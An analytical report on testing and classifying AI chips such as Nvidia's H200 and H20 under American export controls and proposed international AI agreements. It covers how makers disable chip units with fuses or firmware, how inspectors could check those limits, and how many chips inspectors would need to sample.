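The first sizeable deliveries became public in August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The delay had been in Beijing, where the government must approve each purchase by a Chinese buyer. Tom's Hardware describes officials there steering most of the licensed chips towards Hong Kong. Nobody seems to have blamed the laboratory check for a delay.

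Nvidia's H200 sales to China grew in the autumn, reaching $2.4 billion in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At the price of about $27,000 per chip given in Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, including those already approved.

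On 19 November the programme came under attack from a House committee and in the press. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licence figures. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, summarised The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals, and two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not independently verified these claims. BIS grants licences before the laboratory tests the chips, so the reported pressure to approve licences is not evidence that anyone skipped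 a test.

A BIS spokesperson responded to the criticism by citing the "significant additional national security-related requirements" in the January rule. But the public complaints are mostly about who is buying the chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a New York Times investigation that found the listed office of New Matrix, an approved buyer, empty. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October although it was on an American blacklist. Accurate laboratory tests could have passed all of those chips, because a genuine H200 has the same TPP whoever buys it.

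### The laboratories' results

There appears to be no public record of which laboratories have done the testing, what procedure they followed or whether any batch has failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* has no entry on testing laboratories, although its 2026 entry on advanced computing may mention them.

Some of this information is unpublished because of how the system is designed. BIS receives each laboratory's name, but the rule does not require it to publish the name, and licence applications are normally confidential. The House committee's chairman had to use special powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main American export-control law, to release the licence details.

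The conditions that BIS attached to individual licences might include a test procedure. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed back edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Khaleej Times reports that it was unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The department called the resulting conditions "lengthy and robust".

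At the July hearing, Kessler said that the chips had to meet strict security requirements, including a check on whether they perform to their actual specifications, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (*엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작…미 정부 "매우 적은 양"*). This confirms that officials regard the test as part of the deal, but it does not show how anyone carries it out.

The lack of any reported failure is weak evidence that the tests work. Laboratories that certified these 89,000 chips from their labels alone would have found no faults, and thorough laboratories probably would have found none either, because the chips are a mature Nvidia model.

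### A safeguard or a way to collect a tariff

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release that the test is meant to verify a product's "performance and security", although the figures that laboratories must confirm are all about performance. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) says the requirement is meant to ensure that only chips within BIS's technical criteria are exported.

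Other observers think the purpose of the testing is to raise money. When President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, he wanted 25 per cent of the proceeds for the government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics cited in Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* argue that the cut also breaks the Export Control Reform Act's ban on fees tied to licences.

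The laboratory requirement offers a way round the constitutional problem. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold straight to China would never touch American soil. Because it has to visit an American laboratory first, it enters the country as an import and a 25 per cent tariff can apply. Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, note that the rule and the tariff took effect on the same day, and presume that the chips would pay it on arrival. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) states outright that BIS routed the chips through American laboratories for the sake of the tariff. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, calls the method "ingenious, but legally dubious". (The post also claims that the government has to certify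 the laboratories, but BIS only sets criteria and reserves the right to reject them.)

The rule on where chips ship from supports the tariff explanation. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for an H200 shipped to China from anywhere outside the United States, even though the chip is physically identical. If capability were the only concern, an American laboratory with a branch in Taiwan could do the testing. The tariff would also raise a quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion, or $600 million, if it applied to the full sale price.

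The tariff probably explains why the chips must come to the United States, but collecting it doesn't require an independent laboratory. BIS could have required only that the chips pass through an American port. The choice of who may test them probably reflects a wish for a safeguard, since Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through another company only a few years earlier. Testing in the United States also lets American officials visit the laboratory and prosecute anyone who signs a false certificate. BIS took far more care over where the chips must go and who may test them than over how the laboratory should measure them.

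### Why the H200 is an easy case

The United States has applied its testing regime to chips that are about as easy to check as any could be. Nvidia publishes the H200's specifications and sells it around the world, so a laboratory can buy one from an American dealer and use it as a reference. Nvidia can supply the driver, boards and documentation, and it could lose a business worth billions of dollars if a laboratory caught it cheating. The H200 is also well below the TPP limit.

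AMD's MI325X would be harder to test, because it is so close to the limit that the result could depend on an unwritten tolerance. Even so, the laboratory's task is to confirm figures that AMD has published and wants to prove.

A treaty inspector might have no such statement. Huawei, for example, has published no chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B. An American laboratory that received a 910B under the January rule would have nothing to compare its readings with until Huawei filled in the application. It would then have to decide whether to trust Huawei's software.

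## Can a chip be sold as weaker than it is?

Manufacturers routinely sell chips as weaker than they are, for honest reasons. A die often contains more arithmetic units than the finished product uses, and many chips could run faster than their rated clock speed. Die analysis shows all the units on the die, while a performance test measures the chip only as configured, so the two methods can put the same chip on opposite sides of a limit. The main question is then whether the owner could enable the unused units or raise the clock speed.

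### Why manufacturers switch off parts of a die

Dust and small faults in the manufacturing process leave defects scattered across every wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If the defects fall at random, the share of perfect dies is:

Perfect share = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The GH100, the logic die in Nvidia's H100 and H200, covers 8.14 square centimetres. Assuming 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 44 per cent of the dies would have no defects, and Nvidia would have to throw away the rest if it sold only those. Designers avoid this by building the die from many copies of one block and selling it with a few copies switched off. The GH100 has 144 processor blocks and the main version of the H100 uses 132, so a die with up to 12 bad blocks can still become an H100.

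The factory tests each die and sorts it by quality, a step called binning. It then marks the blocks to be disabled by blowing fuses, tiny links in the silicon that a pulse of current permanently breaks. Each time the chip starts, its control circuits read the fuses and leave those blocks off.

Manufacturers also bin dies by speed. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so raising the clock speed generally requires raising the voltage. A contributor to the Nvidia developer forum thread *Achievable vs specification clock frequency* puts the usable range at roughly 0.7 to 1.05 volts, above which a chip ages early or fails. Manufacturers pick a rated clock speed that nearly all the dies in a bin can sustain, so the better ones can run somewhat faster than their rating.

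A company can reduce a chip's performance in the same ways whether it wants to sell one design at several prices or bring a chip under an export limit. The table ranks these methods from hardest to easiest to reverse.

| Limit | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|
| Defective units | Nobody |
| Units disabled by fuses | Nobody, unless the designer left a way round the fuses |
| Links or memory left unconnected in the package | A company able to repackage the die |
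| Clock and power limits in firmware | Whoever can change the firmware, but only up to what the voltage and cooling allow |
| Units or functions disabled in firmware | Whoever holds the maker's signing key or finds a flaw |
| Limits in the driver | Anyone able to modify or replace the driver |

Blowing a fuse to disable a block leaves the block's circuitry on the chip. The fuse stores a bit, which other circuits read to control whether the block runs. If the designer gave the chip a test mode that ignores the fuses, anyone who knew how to enter it could use the disabled blocks.

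The same model can also change from one batch to the next. In 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found they could restore its disabled units with firmware from a more expensive card. AMD reportedly prevented this in later batches by disabling the units in hardware. An inspector who tested only a late card would have concluded that the limit was permanent on every card.

### The H20 and the H100

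Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits on 17 October 2023. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia already had samples, and Fierce Electronics repeated their forecast that mass production would begin in December. Designing a large die from scratch takes years, so Nvidia almost certainly adapted an existing one.

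The other evidence also suggests that the H20 uses the GH100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 uses 78 of the same 144 blocks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* gives the GH100's area as 814 square millimetres, which is large enough to keep the H20 under its density limit. Nobody seems to have published a photograph of an H20 die, so the shared design remains an inference, though a strong one.

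Calculated from the 8-bit speeds that IFP lists, the H100's TPP of 15,832 is 6.7 times the H20's 2,368. IFP's summary puts the H200's speed advantage over the H20 at "almost 6x", which is lower than its own figures imply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts it at more than six times.

Defects can't explain why Nvidia sold so many GH100 dies as H20s. IFP estimates that Nvidia produced 3.5 million chips of this generation in 2024, including about 1 million H20s. At the defect rate assumed above, practically no die would have more than 12 bad blocks. Even at ten times that rate, only about one die in fourteen would have more than 12 defects. Most H20s therefore probably contain working blocks that Nvidia switched off.

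The missing blocks explain only part of the gap in speed. Going from 132 blocks to 78 reduces the speed by a factor of 1.7, so each remaining block must also be about four times slower at the matrix arithmetic that TPP measures. A lower clock speed could explain this if the H20 ran at about 0.46 GHz, compared with 1.83 GHz for the H100. Wccftech's benchmark results make that unlikely. In Geekbench, which runs general computing tasks, the H20 scored about 249,000 points, against roughly 280,000 for an H100 with 114 blocks. The H20's faster memory may have helped, but probably not enough to make up for a clock speed four times lower.

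Nvidia must therefore have restricted the matrix units. It has not explained how, and the method matters more than the missing blocks do. An anonymous commenter in a Tom's Hardware forum thread, *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*, wrote that Nvidia has disabled blocks with fuses for years and that new firmware can't restore those blocks. This matches normal industry practice, but a forum comment is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain how Nvidia slowed the matrix units. The table shows what would happen if either restriction failed.

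| State of the chip | TPP | Performance density | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold: 78 blocks, slowed matrix units | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the lines in 3A090 |
| 132 blocks, slowed matrix units | about 4,010 | 4.9 | Over 3A090.b |
| 78 blocks, full-speed matrix units | about 9,360 | 11.5 | Over 3A090.a |
| 132 blocks, full-speed matrix units | 15,832 | 19.5 | Over 3A090.a |

If Nvidia disabled the blocks with fuses but the matrix units only with firmware, someone who bypassed the firmware would have a chip with a TPP almost twice the limit of 4,800.

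An inspector with a die photograph would see all 144 blocks and their 576 matrix units. Judging from the H100's published speed, each matrix unit can perform 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The whole die would therefore have a TPP of about 17,270 at 1.83 GHz, and would exceed 4,800 at any clock speed above 0.51 GHz. An inspector relying on the photograph would class the H20 as restricted, while one relying on a benchmark would class it as permitted, because no program could get a TPP above 2,368 from the chip as sold.

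Counting the compute units on the silicon would also misjudge chips that nobody has deliberately slowed. AMD builds the MI325X with eight compute dies of 40 compute units each, but enables only 38 per die to allow for defects. An inspector who counted all 40 would get a TPP of about 22,000 instead of 20,900 and wrongly conclude that the chip exceeds the January 2026 limit.

### Which verdict a limit should follow

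BIS judges a chip as it is sold, because it accepts the maker's highest claimed speed as the theoretical maximum. Exporters who notify BIS of chips that qualify for a licence exception must include the maker's data sheet or a similar document showing how the maker designs and markets the chip, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023).

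Under the same FAQs, exporters should count the whole logic die, including any memory on it, when they calculate performance density. Disabling blocks therefore helps a chip comply in two ways, because the blocks no longer add to its speed but their area still lowers its density.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has apparently published no guidance on whether clock speeds above the rated value count. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials considered writing a practical guide to the calculations after exporters asked for one, but simplified the rule's text instead. Going by that text, an unadvertised clock speed doesn't count, but an inspector could use the phrase about the theoretical maximum to argue that it does.

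Makers have designed some chips so close to the limits that a slightly higher clock speed would put them over. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a graphics card released for the Chinese market in late 2023, has a TPP of about 4,700 at its rated clock speed and would reach the 4,800 limit at a speed 2 per cent higher. The H20 and the MI325X have even less room below their own limits. Cool, well-powered processors can often exceed their rated clock speed by that much, so counting the spare speed would probably put all three over the limits that their makers aimed to meet.

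A better principle is that a limit should count whatever performance the owner could enable without making a new chip. A state needs centrifuges to re-enrich uranium that it has diluted, and the owner of a properly fused chip would similarly need a factory to restore its performance. Limiting a chip in firmware is more like locking away highly enriched uranium and not declaring it. This principle would permit a fused H20 but not one limited only by firmware.

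This principle is harder to apply than BIS's, because an inspector has to find out how the maker disabled each unit. It would also have to allow a small margin for clock speed, or almost any chip designed to meet a limit exactly would fail.

### Reduced links, edited specifications and a mining limit

BIS's original rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if its processing speed was equivalent to at least 4,800 in today's TPP and its links moved at least 600 GB/s in total. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of only 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 by cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s.

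A test of computing speed could not have distinguished an A800 from an A100, and their dies would probably have looked the same in a photograph. An inspector would have had to test the links, and a low reading would not have proved that they couldn't run faster. BIS removed this problem in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the limit, so both chips were controlled.

No public report describes anyone restoring the links on an A800 or H800. Buyers could instead write software that made better use of the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

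Limits on the links between chips can also be set outside the chip, so an inspector who tested a single chip wouldn't see them. IFP notes that in 2023 Nvidia advertised a network switch that could join 256 chips of the H100's generation into one fast group, but now sells it for groups of eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia did this by removing support for larger groups from the firmware, and thinks Chinese companies might be able to build larger groups of H200s. As a precedent, it cites Google joining two eight-chip A100 systems into a group of 16 in 2020.

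In August 2022 the Chinese designer Biren presented the BR100, a processor made by TSMC. Its peak of 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations a second is equivalent to a TPP of 16,384, so only a link speed below 600 GB/s could keep it out of the October rule. According to press reports that compared archived copies of Biren's website, the company lowered the advertised link speed from 640 to 576 GB/s after BIS announced the rule.

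Outsiders could not tell whether Biren had changed the chip or only the web page. Changing the chip would have been easy to justify, because Nvidia was doing the same thing openly. In October 2023, BIS added Biren to its list of restricted companies, so the chip's specifications no longer decided whether TSMC could make it. The January 2026 policy's requirement to explain changed specifications would at least bring an edit like Biren's to BIS's attention.

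Nvidia's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining is a well-known failure of a software limit. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 graphics card with a restriction that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia said the driver, the firmware and the chip checked each other to enforce the limit. Within three weeks of the launch, it accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit for some users. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed later that year and almost all of it by May 2022.

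The mining limit was unusually hard to defend because Nvidia had to leave the hardware at full speed for games, so it had to recognise mining from the way a program behaved. A limit on all matrix arithmetic would be simpler to enforce. Still, the mining limit lasted about 15 months even though Nvidia wanted it to hold and had the skill to build it well.

### Checking that a limit is permanent

An inspector can check in several ways whether a maker has permanently disabled units. The costs in the table are rough estimates for one chip model.

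| Check | Cost | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Read the design documents for the fuses and control circuits | Weeks of specialist work; the maker must disclose trade secrets | Whether the silicon matches the documents |
| Read the fuses electronically | Minutes per chip, with the maker's software | Whether the chip reports them truthfully |
| Photograph the fuses under a microscope | At least one chip and days or weeks of laboratory work | What each fuse controls, and whether other chips are the same |
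| Test across clock speeds and voltages | About a day per chip, with a risk of damage | Units that are switched off, and settings that firmware blocks |

The design documents are the most useful source. They show which circuits read each fuse, whether a test mode can override the fuses, and whether a limit depends on fuses or firmware. An inspector could compare the documents with the silicon. This would be easier than the Bochum team's search of whole chips, because the inspector would only need to examine the small area that holds the fuses and their control circuits. But a government that designed the cheat would try to keep the override out of the documents and spread it through other parts of the chip.

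Reading the fuses electronically is the cheapest check, and an inspector could use it on every chip in a sample. But it relies on the driver and firmware, which a dishonest maker would alter. Microscopy doesn't rely on this software, but it destroys the chip. The laboratory work would probably cost more than the chip, since IFP's estimates use a price of $11,500 for an H20. Some fuse designs also leave little visible trace when the factory programs them.

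In a clock and voltage test, the inspector runs a calculation with a known answer, raises the clock in small steps until errors appear, then raises the voltage and repeats. This gives the highest speed at which the enabled units work correctly, which is a much better upper bound than a single benchmark. If the firmware refuses settings above the rated clock, the test shows only the limit the maker has set. The inspector would then need the maker to unlock the settings, or a test board that supplies the clock signal and power from outside the chip.

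None of these checks covers changes made after the inspection. After the 2022 rule, one company told BIS that a Chinese computer could be below the supercomputer threshold when sold and that its operator could quietly upgrade it later. New firmware could also upgrade a chip, with no delivery of parts for an inspector to notice. IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage over chips once they are in China, so an export check has to establish how the chip could perform after later changes. Treaty inspectors, however, could return and repeat the test, as the IAEA does at declared sites.

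### How many people would have to keep the secret

Hidden performance is of little use unless the people running the chips can unlock it. In a commercial market, thousands of customers would need the unlocking method, along with software, power supplies and cooling suited to the faster chip. Any of their employees could reveal the method, and any researcher who bought the chip could publish an unexpectedly high benchmark result. The mining limit is consistent with this, since the programs that defeated it were sold publicly and were widely known within days.

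The H20 is further evidence. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million were installed by the end of 2025. Turning them all into H100s would have given their owners the equivalent of about 1.2 million more H100s. Chinese companies had skilled engineers and a strong reason to try, but there is no public report of anyone succeeding. This suggests that Nvidia limited the chip with fuses or something about as permanent, although a company that had succeeded would have had good reasons to keep quiet.

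Physical signs would also be hard to hide at scale. The H100 uses up to 700 watts and the H20 up to 400, so 10,000 unlocked chips could need an extra 3 megawatts, not counting cooling. An inspector who found a supposedly slow chip with power circuits and cooling built for a much faster one would have good reason to examine the chip's fuses.

The argument is much weaker when a government controls both the chipmaker and the data centres. A few firmware engineers could prepare the unlocked version, and a handful of operators could install it at one site. Programs wouldn't need rewriting if the maker's software adjusted automatically to the number of available units. No independent researcher would own a chip, and staff would face severe penalties for talking. An inspector can reasonably rely on leaks when anyone can buy the processor, but needs the fuse and firmware checks when it is sold only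 to a few state customers.

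## How would inspectors get from one tested chip to a whole stockpile?

A thorough examination of a chip, with die analysis, performance tests and a check of its fuses, takes weeks and destroys at least one unit. A single delivery can contain 10,000 chips, and no inspectorate could examine that many so closely. Inspectors would instead classify each design once, in depth, and then use quicker checks to confirm that other units are copies of it.

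Chips suit this approach better than uranium does. Two identical-looking drums can hold uranium of different enrichment, so inspectors can infer little about one from a reading of the other. A chip factory prints every die of a design from the same set of masks, the stencils for the circuit pattern, so inspectors can count the arithmetic units on one die and apply that number to every copy. But if they misclassify the design, the mistake also applies to every copy, and checking more copies won't reveal it.

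### Matching a unit to a known design

The laboratory that classifies a design can keep its die photograph as a reference. Inspectors then open another unit, photograph its die and overlay the two pictures. The outlines of the cores and caches should line up, and a different design would be obvious. This destroys a chip each time, and it doesn't show how the maker configured the die. Nvidia's H20 and H100 almost certainly share a die, so their photographs would match despite the large gap in speed.

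Inspectors can make a similar comparison without opening the package by taking an X-ray image. Designers place the solder bumps under a die where its circuits need power and signals, so two designs rarely have the same pattern of bumps. Inspectors can compare the pattern with the reference in minutes and return the chip. But a government could deceive them by designing a second die to fit the same bumps, and an X-ray image can't show which blocks the maker has disabled.

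Electronic identifiers can distinguish an H20 from an H100 if inspectors can trust them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a determined adversary could defeat ordinary serial numbers. They suggest using a secret signing key like the one in Nvidia's H100, but think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments. A government that extracted the key could load it into another chip, which would then pass as an H100.

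One proposed alternative is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that measures tiny accidental differences between chips. For example, the circuit may compare many pairs of identically designed paths and record which path in each pair is faster. The pattern of results is different in every chip, and even the manufacturer can't choose it. This fingerprint identifies a single unit but doesn't measure its speed, so inspectors still have to test the unit once. On later visits, they only need to confirm that it is the same one.

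Inspectors could sensibly combine these checks, using X-rays to confirm the design, a short performance test to look for units running faster than declared, and the fingerprint to recognise each chip next time. They shouldn't rely on the model name, because Huawei may have sold Ascend 910Cs with dies from two makers, and a laboratory might then have to classify two designs under one name.

### How many chips to check

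BIS leaves the size of a "representative sample" to its testing laboratories, but there is a standard way to calculate one. IAEA inspectors use this approximation to decide how many containers in a store to measure:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in the stock, and D is the number of bad items the inspectors want to be able to catch. The sample size is n, and β is the risk they accept of finding no bad items in the sample.

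Suppose 100 chips in a stockpile of 10,000, or 1 per cent, are more powerful than the owner has declared. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, β, the chance of missing them all, is 0.05. The hundredth root of 0.05 is about 0.9705, so inspectors need to sample 10,000 × (1 − 0.9705), or about 295 chips. At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters gave for an H200, destroying them would cost about $8 million, or 3 per cent of the value of the stock.

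If only 0.1 per cent of the chips are bad, D falls to 10. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so the inspectors would have to destroy about 2,590 chips worth about $70 million, which is about a quarter of the stock.

The number of chips inspectors need to test hardly depends on the size of the stock if the share of bad chips stays the same. In a stock of a million with 1 per cent bad, the sample is still only about 300. But if 100 of the million are bad, it rises to about 29,500. An agreement would therefore have to specify how many bad chips matter, and governments have not agreed on a figure. For nuclear material, the IAEA starts from the amount a state would need for a bomb, which it sets at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and calculates how many containers the state would have to tamper with to get it.

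Inspectors would also have to choose the detection probability. Testing only 69 randomly chosen chips would give a 50 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 bad chips in a stock of 10,000. Five visits with fresh random samples of that size would give a 97 per cent chance overall, provided the bad chips stayed in the stock. Baker notes that the IAEA accepts lower detection probabilities in a country once it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear facilities there.

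If inspectors find no bad chips in a sample of 295, it is unlikely that 1 per cent or more of the stockpile is bad, but a cheater could still be hiding dozens of bad chips.

### What a first screen saves

Inspectors can avoid destroying most of the sampled chips by screening them with X-rays, identifier checks and short performance tests, and opening only those that look wrong. If the screen catches 90 per cent of bad chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, the sample has to be slightly larger to make up for the bad chips it misses.

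| Bad chips among 10,000 | Sample if inspectors open every chip | Cost of destroyed chips | Sample if they screen first | Chips they then open | Cost of destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 30 | $0.8 million | 34 | about 3 | under $0.1 million |
| 100 (1%) | 295 | $8 million | 328 | about 6 | about $0.2 million |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,589 | $70 million | 2,877 | about 31 | about $0.8 million |

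The assumed 1 per cent false-alarm rate may be too low, since laboratories looking for counterfeit parts typically had error rates above 10 per cent. At a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the inspectors in the middle row would open about 35 chips, at a cost of almost $1 million, which is still far less than $8 million. An inspectorate shouldn't accuse anyone on the strength of a screen alone, because most of the flagged chips would be false alarms.

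The assumption that the screen misses bad chips at random is more important. If it misses one in ten at random, inspectors only need a larger sample. But if the owner has found a trick that the screen can't detect, such as a dormant firmware unlock, the screen will miss every bad chip, however large the sample. Inspectors should therefore fully examine some of the chips that pass. Examining about 30 of them, chosen at random, would give a 95 per cent chance of finding the trick if it affected a tenth of the stock and the full examination could detect it.

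All of these figures depend on the inspectors choosing the sample. Under Baker's procedure, they would pick identifiers at random from the owner's register, and the operator would have to produce the corresponding chips. An operator could avoid producing a chip by claiming that it had just left the building, so Baker suggests that sites hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. He also recommends short notice, random timing and inspectors at the exits to stop anyone moving chips between rooms during a visit.

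### What proposals for AI agreements ask of inspectors

Researchers have published several proposals for inspecting AI chips under an international agreement. They describe in fair detail how to count and identify chips, but they mostly assume that inspectors already know which chips the agreement covers.

In 2023, Baker proposed an agreement that would require certain features in "cutting-edge" AI chips, as a demonstration and not as a policy recommendation. Governments would declare each chip's location, technical specifications and unique identifier, and inspectors would check random samples for tampering. Baker leaves open which chips the agreement would cover, and he does not explain how inspectors would detect a false declaration that a chip was too slow to count.

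Baker estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost anywhere from less than the IAEA's work to ten times as much. He bases this on the number of inspections, the number of items examined and the interruptions to data centres. Those measures leave out the value of destroyed chips, which could be the largest expense if inspectors had to open hundreds of them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors at data centres compare chip identifiers with declared inventories and confirm that the site uses only approved chip models. This assumes that somebody has already classified each model. The paper also suggests examining samples at chip factories, possibly partway through production, to check that the chips contain required control mechanisms. Inspectors could use the same access to classify designs, and a bare die is much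 cheaper to destroy than a finished processor with its memory.

Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification mechanisms takes its definition of an AI chip from the American export controls, so it relies on TPP, performance density and marketing for data centres, and shares the difficulties of checking them. They expect that the definition may have to change over time. They also say that governments may need to evaluate one another's chip designs and test finished chips, which is close to what classification would require, but they propose this to confirm that the chips contain the agreed security mechanisms, not to establish how fast they are.

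*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, gives the most concrete definition. It covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which have a total TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 GB of memory. It sets no limit on the individual chip. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' type, number and identifiers, which they would update at least every 90 days.

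Adding up capacity removes the sharp line between one chip and the next, but inspectors still need a figure for each model, and a mistake in that figure carries over into the total for every site that uses the model. The memory limit is easier to check than the TPP limit, because inspectors can count memory stacks in an X-ray image. Memory alone can also put a site over the limit. Nine H200s have 1,269 GB by Nvidia's advertised figure of 141 GB each, just under the memory limit, but their stacks physically hold 1,296 GB, just over it. Ten H200s are over the memory limit by either figure, although their combined TPP is well below that of 16 H100s.

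Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others, and that a chip's function and capabilities are hard to judge from the outside. They leave a more precise definition to an annex, but suggest that large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix units identify today's AI chips. These features would help an inspector recognise an AI chip but wouldn't reveal its TPP.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, including the last three. Seven call for a register of chip locations, seven call for on-site inspectors, and three include inspections of chip factories. They say that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track, but their analysis does not depend on the type, and their list of policies has no category for determining a chip's class. Because they group similar policies together, a proposal could contain details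 on this that their list omits.

Their main conclusion is that hidden chips would be an agreement's first serious weakness as violations come to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A random sample represents only the stock it was drawn from, so even perfect tests of declared chips would give inspectors no information about chips the owner never declared.

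### What owners would object to

Owners could object that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The objection is weak for chips on open sale, because a competitor can already buy one and pay TechInsights to analyse it. It is much stronger for a processor that a government makes only for its own data centres. Inspectors also need some evidence that a teardown doesn't normally reveal, such as documents on fuses and firmware. A rival's experts would learn from these documents how to unlock the chip and perhaps how to attack it.

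Governments have accepted comparable risks in arms control. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. According to Scher and colleagues, a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and in some cases X-ray them, but not go inside the vehicles or the factories. X-raying sealed chip packages would be a similar compromise.

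A joint laboratory could limit what each side learns from the more invasive tests. Specialists from both sides would examine the chip together and release only agreed results, such as its TPP or whether it is above the limit. Scher and colleagues include a similar rule for monitored AI training, which bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. But both sides would have to trust the laboratory's equipment. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem with shared data centres, where either government might suspect the other of planting a hidden weakness in the hardware. Outsiders would also find it harder to spot the laboratory's mistakes if it reported only "above" or "below".

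Reference samples would limit how many chips inspectors have to destroy. Inspectors could take five units of each model, analyse some fully and seal the rest for later comparisons and disputes. Five H200s would cost about $135,000, which the inspectorate could pay. The inspectors would have to pick the units from the working stock themselves, because an owner who supplied them could hand over chips that had been deliberately slowed.

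Scher and colleagues' draft would also require an owner to keep treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials have supervised their destruction. Inspectors could analyse some of these chips with almost no loss to the owner. They would be useful for studying a known design but could not replace a random sample, because the owner largely decides which chips to retire.

For most commercial chips, the simplest remedy would be for governments to agree on a list of models with a TPP and memory figure for each. They could set the figures once, using published specifications and a few joint tests, and routine inspectors would then only have to confirm that a unit matched its entry. Each entry should specify the die and fuse settings as well as the product name, because makers sometimes change a chip without renaming it, as AMD did with the Radeon HD 6950.

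A list would do little good if a government could keep its best processor off it. Negotiators could follow the approach of BIS's foundry rule and treat every unlisted data-centre chip as above the limit until its owner submits it for classification. An owner could still refuse the examination to protect secrets, but would then have to accept the restrictions that apply to the most powerful chips.
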